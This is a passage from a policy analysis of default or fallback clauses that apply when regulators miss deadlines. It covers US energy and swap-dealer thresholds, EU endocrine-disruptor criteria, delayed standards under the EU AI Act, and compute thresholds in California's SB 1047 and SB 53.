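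The standard is hard to remove partly because an "anti-backsliding" provision forbids the department to weaken an existing efficiency standard. This made the dispute over the trigger more important. A department that wanted to avoid the 45-lumen standard could not repeal it once it took effect, so it had to argue that the standard had never taken effect.

### Swap dealers and a threshold that never fell

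The swap-dealer threshold had a simple trigger, a date. The trouble was that the regulators who wrote the date could also change it.

The Dodd-Frank Act told regulators to exempt firms that deal in only a small quantity of swaps. In 2012 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission set the main limit at $3 billion of dealing over 12 months, measured by notional amount, the sum used to calculate the parties' payments. The CFTC calculated its figure by multiplying the estimated size of the US swap market by 0.001%, a ratio that several commenters had suggested. Because the regulators had little data, they allowed a temporary limit of $8 billion. When the temporary limit expired, the $3 billion limit would apply automatically unless the CFTC acted.

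The CFTC twice postponed a scheduled drop in its swap dealer threshold, then cancelled it. Orders in October 2016 and October 2017 moved the drop from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018 and then to the end of 2019, according to the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018). In November 2018 the commissioners voted 5–0 to keep the $8 billion threshold permanently, according to Skadden's *CFTC Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Threshold for Swap Dealer De Minimis Exception* (2018). The 2012 rule had expressly allowed the CFTC to set a new date or propose a new threshold after its staff had studied the market.

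CFTC staff analyzed about 4.4 million transactions from 2017, involving 39,107 parties and $221.1 trillion in notional amount. About 98% of the transactions already involved at least one registered dealer (Berkovitz, 2018, *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception*). Cutting the threshold to $3 billion would have added less than 0.1% of swaps to that group. The cost would have fallen on smaller firms, such as energy producers that deal in swaps as a sideline, and some would probably have stopped offering them. The CFTC also thought that regular changes to a threshold would make it harder for firms to plan.

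Reports of trades did not say whether a firm was dealing or protecting itself against a price change, so the staff had to guess from the kind of firm and its number of trading partners. They also could not calculate notional amounts for swaps on physical commodities such as oil and grain, where only 86% of transactions involved a registered dealer. Despite these gaps, the figures are good evidence that $8 billion was the better threshold for most of the market. If the regulators had followed the 2012 schedule, they would have imposed a stricter threshold with little benefit.

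Giancarlo (2018) said in *Statement of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding the Final Rule* that the decision would give the market certainty, but much of the uncertainty had come from the temporary limit and its changing end date.

The SEC wrote similar rules for security-based swaps, which mostly depend on a single company's debt or shares. It set separate limits for credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and for all other types.

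| Type of swap | Temporary limit | Planned lower limit | Planned date of the fall | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most swaps (CFTC) | $8 billion | $3 billion | 31 December 2017 | Postponed it twice, then cancelled it in 2018 |
| Credit default swaps (SEC) | $8 billion | $3 billion | 8 November 2026 | Exempted affected firms until 8 May 2028 |
| Other security-based swaps (SEC) | $400 million | $150 million | 8 November 2026 | Exempted affected firms until 8 May 2028 |

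The SEC postponed the lower thresholds because its staff were late with a report on them. The staff were supposed to finish the report by November 2024 but had not published it by January 2026. In its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026), the SEC reasoned that the thresholds might fall and then rise again if the report supported higher ones. Firms could already have been counting their trades against the lower limits, because the test looks back 12 months. The SEC used a general power to grant exemptions in the public interest, so it did not have to amend the rule.

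The report, published in May 2026, showed how poor the original information had been. In 2012 the regulators had estimated that swaps other than credit default swaps made up about one-twentieth of security-based swap activity. The SEC (2026) found that in 2024 they made up $4,612.8 trillion of the $4,621.4 trillion total, or more than 99%. The staff warned that the two sets of data differ in scope and that the recent reports contain errors, but those problems probably do not account for the whole gap. In July 2026 two trade associations, ISDA and SIFMA (2026), asked the SEC to keep the higher limits, arguing that registered dealers already handled most of the activity. Their members can operate under those limits while the SEC decides, so a long delay would not hurt them.

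### Mortgages and debit-card fees

In the bulb and swap cases, the agency kept the fallback from taking effect. Brad Lipton's *Statutory Hammers* focuses more on what happens in court after an agency issues a rule. It compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act and argues that strict defaults protect rules from lawsuits.

The mortgage part of the Act contained strict standards, including a requirement that lenders check that borrowers could repay. Many of these standards would take effect automatically 18 months after the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened, unless the bureau had written rules by then. Any rules that departed from the statutory standards had to take effect within a year. Lenders responded with data and detailed arguments. For example, they wanted the bureau to ignore certain upfront charges on small loans. The bureau refused but adjusted the limits. "No lawsuits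 followed," Lipton writes. Mortgage trade groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules in a case that threatened the bureau's existence.

The part on debit cards required the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that merchants pay on debit purchases "reasonable and proportional" to costs, but gave no number to apply until the Fed wrote a rule. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, and in 2011 adopted one of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. Merchants sued for a lower cap and lost in the D.C. Circuit. A later suit in North Dakota reached the Supreme Court in 2024 on the question of time limits for suing, and the trial court then struck the rule down nationwide. The case was on appeal when Lipton wrote.

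Lipton argues that banks had nothing to lose by suing, since without the rule there would be no cap, and that a statutory default would have made them more hesitant. But merchants, whom the cap was meant to help, brought the lawsuits Lipton describes. If Congress had set a default cap of 10 cents, as Lipton suggests, and the Fed had then raised it to 21, merchants would have had more reason to sue, because overturning the Fed's rule would have restored the 10-cent cap. Lipton recognizes this incentive elsewhere in the essay, urging public interest groups to challenge rules that depart from strict statutory defaults.

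The two industries also differ in ways unrelated to drafting. A debit fee is a direct transfer from merchants to banks, and both groups have trade associations with money for lawyers. Individual borrowers have no comparable organizations. Mortgage lenders had also just been at the center of a financial crisis, which made a public fight over lending standards unattractive. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations from the effect of the default. A better test would record who sued over each Dodd-Frank rule and compare all the rules with strict defaults to all those without.

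Lipton's own discussion of credit-card late fees complicates the theory further. A 2009 law required these fees to be reasonable and proportional and let regulators set a "safe harbor", an amount that counts as reasonable. Lipton regards the statute as a hammer because its standard was probably stricter than the safe harbor. In 2024 the bureau cut the safe harbor to $8 for most late payments, but a Texas court blocked the change. Lipton suggests that the bureau should first have removed the old safe harbor, so that companies would face the statutory standard while the bureau wrote a new safe harbor.

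Once an agency has set a threshold, a company that defeats a revised one in court usually goes back to the old threshold, not to the hammer's harsh default. A hammer can therefore protect a first rule but do little for later revisions unless the statute also makes the old threshold expire.

Lipton works at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank that favors stronger regulation of business, and argues in the essay for more hammers, including in AI laws. The choice of examples is therefore worth checking, but the point that some limit still applies after a court strikes down a rule backed by a statutory number does not depend on them.

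### Writing a trigger that is hard to dispute

A fallback is hardest to dispute when it depends on a date and a yes-or-no fact that someone other than the late agency can establish. The energy law that contains the light-bulb backstop has an older clause of this kind for refrigerators. Under the text on govinfo, the government's publishing service, California's own 1984 standards would apply in California from 1993 if the Secretary published no final rule revising the refrigerator standards before 1 January 1990. Anyone could check the Federal Register for the rule. The replacement text already existed, and California did not need the Secretary's permission to use it.

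Congress could have written the light-bulb clause the same way. For example, it could have banned sales of bulbs below 45 lumens per watt from 1 January 2020 unless the department had published, before 1 January 2017, a final rule setting a minimum of at least 45 for all general service lamps. That version would not require a finding about the quality of the rulemaking or a comparison of energy savings. It would also put the ban on sellers directly, so a state or a court could apply it without an order from the Secretary.

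Even if the trigger is well worded, an agency can weaken a fallback by narrowing what it covers. In 2019, the Department of Energy denied that the backstop applied and also removed whole categories of bulbs from the definition. If a fallback depends on a definition the agency controls, the statute should specify which definition applies when the deadline passes.

The agency may also have the power to move the date, as the CFTC did, or to exempt everyone affected, as the SEC did. EPA similarly weakened the clause in section 112(j) by rewriting the application process. A drafter can remove these powers for the fallback, but in the swap case an unstoppable trigger would have brought in a threshold that the data did not support. As a compromise, the drafter can let the agency avoid the fallback only if it issues a new threshold through notice and comment before the date. The CFTC used that procedure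 in 2018, when it published its data and answered 43 comment letters, but it had already postponed the threshold's scheduled fall twice by order.

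## What does EU law do when the Commission or a standards body is late?

If the European Commission, the EU's executive, misses a rulemaking deadline, an EU court can declare that it broke the law. Unlike a US court, it cannot set a new deadline, so much depends on the interim rules, if any, that the legislature wrote into the law. A 2012 law on chemicals contained interim criteria, and regulators were still using them more than four years after the Commission's deadline. The AI Act of 2024 had no automatic fallback for late technical standards, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties those standards would have explained.

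### How the Commission sets a technical rule

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of that law. The Commission does so by adopting a delegated act, the nearest EU equivalent of a US agency rule. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers, which pass most EU laws together, must make the essential choices themselves and define the aims, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate. They often treat a number or a scientific test as non-essential and leave it to a delegated act.

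Parliament or the Council can usually take the power back from the Commission, and either can veto a particular act during a fixed period after the Commission adopts it. For either step, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority of member states. Neither can amend the act, so a veto leaves the previous rule in force, or no rule if there was none.

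Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to veto a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission they will not object. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The same procedure governs changes to the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations for the most powerful AI models, so an update to that number would normally take effect three to six months after the Commission had finished its work.

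### Who can sue a late Commission

Article 265 of the same treaty provides an "action for failure to act". Member states and EU institutions, including Parliament and the Council, can bring one without showing that the delay harmed them. A company or an individual can sue only over a measure that the institution should have addressed to them, so private plaintiffs can rarely use the action to demand a general rule. The US Clean Air Act, by contrast, lets "any person" sue EPA over a late rule.

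The plaintiff must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has neither acted nor defined its position within two months, the plaintiff has two more months to go to court. If the plaintiff wins, the court declares the failure unlawful. Article 266 then requires the institution to comply with the judgment, but the court does not write the missing rule. The EU's highest court can fine a member state that ignores its judgments, but the treaty contains no such penalty for the Commission. The General Court of the European Union called these actions "comparatively rare" in its *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015).

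### An interim test for hormone-disrupting chemicals

That case concerned endocrine disruptors, chemicals that harm health by interfering with the hormone system. The Biocidal Products Regulation of 2012 covers products such as disinfectants, wood preservatives and insect repellents. It bars endocrine-disrupting active substances, with exceptions, for example where professionals need the substance to control a serious danger to health.

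The legislators thought it was too early to write a scientific test for such substances, so they told the Commission to set one by delegated act no later than 13 December 2013. An earlier law on crop pesticides, from 2009, also gave the Commission until December 2013 to propose criteria. Until the Commission acted, both laws applied the same interim criteria.

The interim criteria for endocrine disruptors relied on the EU's existing system for classifying dangerous chemicals. A substance counted as an endocrine disruptor if it belonged in the "suspected" class for both causing cancer and harming reproduction. Regulators could also treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it belonged in the "suspected" class for harming reproduction and had toxic effects on hormone-producing organs.

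Regulators could use the interim criteria from the first day because they already classified chemicals this way. But the criteria were based on certain kinds of damage, regardless of how a chemical caused it. They could cover a substance that caused cancer or harmed reproduction without affecting hormones. They could also exclude a substance that disrupted hormones but caused some other kind of harm, or harmed only wildlife, since they covered only effects on human health.

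### Sweden's lawsuit

In October 2013 Sweden complained that the Commission had not put forward a draft of the delegated act, although the Commission had already published draft criteria. *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers, describes what followed. The Commission replied in February 2014, after the deadline had passed, that it intended to assess the impact of the criteria and consult the public. Sweden then formally called on it to act. In May 2014 the Commission answered that the work was still going on, and Sweden sued on 4 July.

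France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, Parliament and the Council supported Sweden in court. The president of the chamber that heard the case gave it priority. The General Court, which hears most such cases first, ruled on 16 December 2015, two years and three days after the deadline.

The Commission argued that the case was inadmissible because it had already defined its position. The court disagreed because telling Sweden that work was under way had not ended the failure to act. The Commission also argued that the date was only a target. The court found a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" and noted that the legislature had never changed the date and the Commission had never proposed changing it. Treating the date as optional would also have upset the division of powers in Article 290 by letting the Commission depart from limits that Parliament and the Council had set.

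The court also rejected the Commission's reasons for the delay. Critics had complained in the summer of 2013 that the draft criteria had no scientific basis and would disrupt the EU's internal market. The court held that this criticism could not excuse the Commission from a legal deadline, and that the legislature had already weighed the market against health and the environment. It also found that no law required an impact assessment, and that the Commission would have had to meet the deadline even if one had been required.

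### What the Commission's screening found

The Commission finished the impact assessment anyway and published it on 15 June 2016 with draft criteria. Its scientists had designed a method for checking existing evidence on about 600 chemicals, and a contractor had begun applying it in May 2015, seven months before the judgment.

The European Commission's *Defining criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors* (2016) compares the interim criteria with three alternatives. All three use the World Health Organization's 2002 definition, under which a chemical is an endocrine disruptor if it alters the function of the hormone system and thereby harms an organism, its offspring or a population. One alternative used this definition alone, another added two categories for chemicals with less evidence against them, and the last added a requirement that the chemical be potent.

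| | Pesticide substances | Biocide substances |
|---|---|---|
| Identified by the interim criteria | 42 | 16 |
| Identified by the WHO definition | 26 | 5 |
| Identified by the WHO definition with a potency requirement | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Identified only by the interim criteria | 37 | 13 |
| Missed by the interim criteria but identified by the WHO definition | 21 | 2 |

The Commission screened 98 biocides and 347 pesticide substances, though an annex gives the pesticide figure as 324. It excluded from the pesticide counts any substance the law already barred as a known or presumed cause of cancer or reproductive harm. Another 127 pesticides and 34 biocides fell into the weaker categories, which would have had no direct legal consequences.

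Only five pesticides met both the interim criteria and the WHO definition. Nearly nine in ten of the pesticides that met the interim criteria did not meet the WHO definition, and the interim criteria missed about four in five of the pesticides that met the WHO definition. The European Commission listed the insecticide malathion, the weedkiller 2,4-D and the fungicide mancozeb among those missed.

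The final version of the screening came out at the end of June 2016. The Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that follows research on chemicals, reported that the interim criteria were still the most conservative option because they identified the highest share of substances. They did identify the most overall, but criteria can do that and still miss most of the substances they are meant to find.

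These figures are rough. The contractor worked quickly from existing studies and considered only the four hormone pathways with internationally agreed tests. The Commission warned that the results were not formal evaluations of any substance. The biocide figures are especially weak because the screening covered only 17% of the active substances in disinfectants, compared with 52% of those in pest control.

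The errors also had less practical effect than they appear to in the table. A chemical that the interim criteria missed still went through a full risk assessment, after which regulators could restrict or refuse it for the harm it caused. Of the 13 biocides that only the interim criteria caught, nine met other grounds for exclusion. One of the two biocides that the interim criteria missed was iodine, which the body needs to make thyroid hormones. The EU's chemicals agency has said that the idea of endocrine disruption is not meaningful for an essential element like iodine.

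The interim criteria still affected who gained from the delay. If the screening was right, makers of the 21 missed pesticides benefited from every year the old test stayed in use, while makers of the 37 others had reason to want a new one. Companies could not have known these numbers in 2013, but *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* (Roger 2017) describes strong industry resistance. If regulators identified a pesticide as an endocrine disruptor, its maker stood to lose the approval, and the legal limit for its residues on food, including imported food, would fall to the lowest amount that laboratories can reliably measure.

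### The final criteria and Parliament's veto

The Commission adopted the biocide criteria in September 2017, three years and nine months late, and they began to apply in June 2018. They follow the WHO definition. Regulators now have to find an adverse effect, an endocrine mode of action and a plausible link between them.

The pesticide criteria took longer. The 2009 law used an older procedure, in which experts from the member states vote on a draft and Parliament or the Council can then block it. The Commission's draft exempted some pesticides that work by disrupting the hormones of the pests they target. On 4 October 2017 Parliament vetoed the draft, saying the Commission had no power to create this exemption. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the criteria in April 2018. They began to apply late that year.

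The interim criteria continued to apply to pesticides while the Commission rewrote its draft. Without them, Parliament would have had to choose between accepting a draft it considered unlawful and having no test at all. A fallback clause can therefore help a legislature reject a bad rule as well as cope with a late one.

It is hard to tell how much Sweden's victory hurried the Commission. The screening was under way before the judgment, and the Commission adopted the biocide criteria 21 months after it, a little over three years after Sweden sued. Agencies took about as long in the US cases where a court did set a date.

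The judgment may have narrowed the criteria. The Commission had originally planned criteria for every sector, including cosmetics and industrial chemicals. After the judgment, it proposed them only for biocides and pesticides, the two areas where it had a legal deadline, and said they would have no direct legal consequences elsewhere. In *Disrupted criteria*, the environmental law group ClientEarth calls that statement misleading and predicts that the narrower criteria will influence how regulators identify endocrine disruptors under other laws. Roger read the judgment as a warning that private opposition does not entitle the Commission to change the level of protection the legislature chose, and thought the Commission ignored that warning in its proposed criteria.

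### Late standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act instead relies on private standards bodies for technical detail. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. These systems must, for example, be accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee them. The Act mostly states these requirements in general terms, and the standards bodies then write harmonised standards that explain how to meet them.

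Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. If no standard exists, the duties still apply on their start date, and each company has to work out how to meet them and persuade regulators that it has. The missing standards under the AI Act left companies without measurable tests for compliance, but companies could still tell whether the Act covered them, because it lists the high-risk uses itself.

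In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, more than a year after the extended deadline.

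Sweden's remedy would not have worked here because CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and Article 265 applies only to EU institutions and bodies. A member state could only have sued the Commission, which had made its request on time.

If the standards bodies miss a deadline, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance. But the Commission does not have to use this power, and the specifications were late as well. A fallback that depends on another optional rulemaking can fail for the same reasons as the original one.

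In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Opening the work to more participants might improve the standards, but it could also delay them.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It directs their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance.

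### How the EU postponed the duties

The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the proposal, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, and no later than fixed dates.

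According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council dropped the readiness condition and kept the longstop dates as fixed deadlines.

| | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and no later than 2 August 2028 |
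| Regulation 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament voted on the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council date. The Parliamentary Research Service says the EU adopted the change on 29 May, probably because it wrote May for June. The May date cannot be right, because two parliamentary committees approved the provisional agreement only on 2 June, by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

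Sources also differ by a day on when negotiators reached the political deal. Agence Europe reports the early hours of 7 May, while *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 6 May. Negotiators probably started on 6 May and finished on 7 May.

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun. In 2011, the US swaps regulator finished its relief order with two days to spare, using a power it already had. The EU had to pass a new law through Parliament and the Council in about eight months. Until late July, a cautious company had to prepare for duties that would probably not begin for more than a year.

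### A readiness test or a fixed date

The Commission's proposal would probably have led to much the same dates as the fixed ones Parliament and the Council chose. Under the proposal, the duties for listed uses could have begun before December 2027 only if the Commission had confirmed by the start of June 2027 that support was ready. That looks unlikely, since one standard was finished by October 2026 and the rest had missed two deadlines. By fixing the dates, Parliament and the Council gave up a small chance of an earlier start but gave companies a date they could plan around.

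The fixed dates also avoided an argument over the trigger, which would have required the Commission to judge whether the available standards and guidance were adequate, even though it had requested the standards and was late with its own specifications. The light-bulb clause in the United States caused years of dispute partly because it required a similar judgment from the agency that was late.

A fixed date can arrive before the standards are ready. The new regulation calls for the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law and create no duties. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to meet the duties without them unless the EU changes the date again. The Commission's proposal had the same problem, because the duties would have begun on the longstop date even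 if the Commission had not confirmed that the supporting measures were available.

The postponement also has a lasting effect on which systems the law covers. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The new regulation clarifies that one unit lawfully on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from launch. Systems intended for public authorities have a narrower exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

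### Supporters and critics

Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so many banks would have faced the duties for such uses in August 2026. Their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still began that month. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, defended the deal because it "ensures legal certainty" (CoinGeek, *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*).

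Members of Parliament criticized the deal from opposite sides. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. They did support the package's ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people. The liberal group Renew Europe and three groups to its right thought the simplification did not go far enough.

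The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, shares the second view. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because, in her account, the EU only gave itself more time. If the demands themselves are the problem, new standards will clarify them but not reduce them. But besides moving dates, the regulation reduced some paperwork, extended concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones and moved AI in machinery to a separate law.

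Campaigners worry about further delays, and in November 2026 civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their concern is reasonable, because the standards bodies missed two deadlines and the EU responded by postponing the duties. Companies that want another postponement can now cite that precedent, and they have less reason to help finish the standards quickly.

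The regulation also gives the Commission a new deadline similar to the one it missed for endocrine disruptors. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object, or four if either extends the period, so the Commission needs to finish by spring 2028 to be safe.

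Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The legislators provided no such fallback for the requirements themselves, which the Commission is to set in delegated acts. If the Commission is late, any member state can sue, as Sweden did, but AI in machinery will be subject only to the general safety rules for machines until the delegated acts apply.

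## What do AI laws say will happen if the threshold is not updated?

In the main AI laws written so far, the old threshold stays in force if nobody updates it. SB 1047 needed a clause to ensure this, because its original definition of a covered model would otherwise have expired at the end of 2026. SB 53, which California passed the following year, needs no such clause because its definition has no end date. The EU's AI Act also keeps its threshold, but lets the Commission add individual models that fall below it.

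Most of the American texts use the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU's threshold is one-tenth of that.

### The two definitions in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of a "covered model", which it defined one way for the period before 1 January 2027 and another way for the period after. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill's text.

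The original definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The definition also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

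The definition for 2027 onward kept both dollar amounts but replaced the operations figures with quantities "determined by the Government Operations Agency", part of the state's executive branch. A separate section ordered the agency to issue regulations setting both quantities by 1 January 2027 "and annually thereafter". The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into models likely to enable critical harm, any similar thresholds in federal law, and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community. A legislative committee's amendments added this updating power (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*).

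The default-continuation clause provided that, if the agency did not adopt a regulation before 1 January 2027, the original definition "shall be operative until the regulation is adopted". A parallel clause did the same for copies of covered models fine-tuned with less computing power.

Without the clause, a missed deadline would have left the law's definition referring to a number that did not exist. Developers would have argued that no model could exceed a threshold nobody had set. The state could have replied that the $100 million test was still in the text, so any model above that cost was covered. The developers' argument is stronger, because a model had to meet both tests and courts are reluctant to penalize people under a law when it is unclear whether it applies to them. The US Tax Court reached a similar result in *Alexander*, where a limit on deductions had no effect because the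 Treasury had never written the regulations needed to define it.

Developers would then have escaped duties they had already been performing. SB 1047 required only developers of covered models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### What the SB 1047 clause did not cover

The clause covered only the first deadline. If the agency had set a figure of 2 × 10^26 in December 2026 and then missed the deadline of 1 January 2028 and every later one, no provision would have described the consequence. The figure would still have remained in force, because the definition referred to the quantity the agency had determined and a regulation stays in force until the agency changes it. The drafters therefore needed an express clause only for the change from the statute's number to the agency's. A person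 harmed by any later delay could have asked a California court for a writ of mandate, the state's nearest equivalent of a federal deadline suit.

The wording also left a small gap. The clause stopped applying once the agency "adopted" a regulation, but regulations took effect only after a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models approved them. If the agency had adopted its figures on 15 December 2026 and the board had approved them in March 2027, the clause would never have applied, and the new figures would have had no legal force for more than two months. A court could have closed the gap by treating adoption as incomplete until the board approved. A drafter can avoid the problem by keeping the old number until the new regulation takes effect.

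A regulation that set only the training figure would have caused a different problem. The clause referred to a regulation governing both the training figure and the fine-tuning figure, so a literal reader would have kept the whole original definition and ignored the new number.

The dollar amounts, by contrast, would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, without any decision by the agency. The agency would have had no power to change them in any other way, which would have limited what an update could achieve.

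At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price of computing then halves, a model trained with 10^26 operations costs $50 million and is outside the law. Only a model that uses more than 2 × 10^26 operations passes the cost test. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever computing became cheaper, even while the default-continuation clause kept the statutory figure at 10^26. The agency could have lowered the operations figure, but a model that cost less than $100 million would still have been outside the law.

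The bill had no fallback for its other regulations. Developers had to begin yearly audits on 1 January 2026, but the agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding audit requirements. For at least the first year, auditors would have relied on the bill's general instruction to follow best practices. A missing audit rule would have made the duty to audit vaguer but would not have removed it, as a missing threshold could have.

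Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that in his veto message he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened an expert group, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set interim criteria instead of a deadline. The Commerce Department was to write its own definitions and update them regularly. Until it wrote them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. SB 1047 later used the same cluster figures.

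The order set no deadline for Commerce to write its own definition, so the interim figures would have applied for as long as the department took. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models and raised the connection speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

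The interim criteria worked as intended for almost 15 months. Companies had a threshold from the start, so the department's delay did not create a gap. But that threshold depended on an executive order, which a new president can cancel alone. A threshold in a statute is harder to remove, as the Department of Energy found with the 45-lumen standard for light bulbs.

### SB 53: advice without a power to change the number

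Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification, so SB 53 has one computing threshold, while SB 1047 had two. SB 53 sets no minimum cost, but it places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with combined annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

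California's updating provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must then recommend to the Legislature "whether and how" to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definitions change only if the Legislature passes a bill.

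The section also gives the department criteria for a good definition. A person should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training starts, whether the law will apply. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. These criteria favor a compute threshold, because a developer plans its computing budget in advance but does not know what a model can do until it has trained it. A capability threshold would do worse on all three criteria.

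The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as is consistent with the purposes of the California law. Congress has not passed one, but if it adopted a definition set at 10^26, the department would have a reason not to recommend changing California's figure.

SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 if the department delivers its advice late or concludes that no change is necessary. It also stays the same if the Legislature ignores, amends or votes down a recommendation, or if the governor vetoes the bill. SB 1047 had a clause that kept the existing threshold in force by default. SB 53 has no such clause, but the result is the same because no part of its definition expires.

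SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its threshold would ordinarily be two years old before a bill acting on the first recommendations could change it. A California bill passed in 2027 normally takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passes it as an urgent measure. An agency with SB 1047's powers could have issued a new threshold during 2026.

The legislators knew that the definition might miss dangerous models. The findings at the start of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

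### Why the Attorney General lost the power to update

Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in early September 2025 and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns".

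The other changes also weakened the bill. Legislators raised the revenue level for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, which would be subject to the law, supported it.

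Companies had one good reason to object to the Attorney General in particular, who enforces SB 53 in court and would also have been able to decide whom it covered. But that objection does not explain why the final law gives no regulator this power, because legislators could have given it to the Department of Technology instead. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* says the department can recommend legislation on the law's scope but cannot write its own rule. Companies therefore probably opposed giving any regulator that power, or at least legislators treated their opposition that way.

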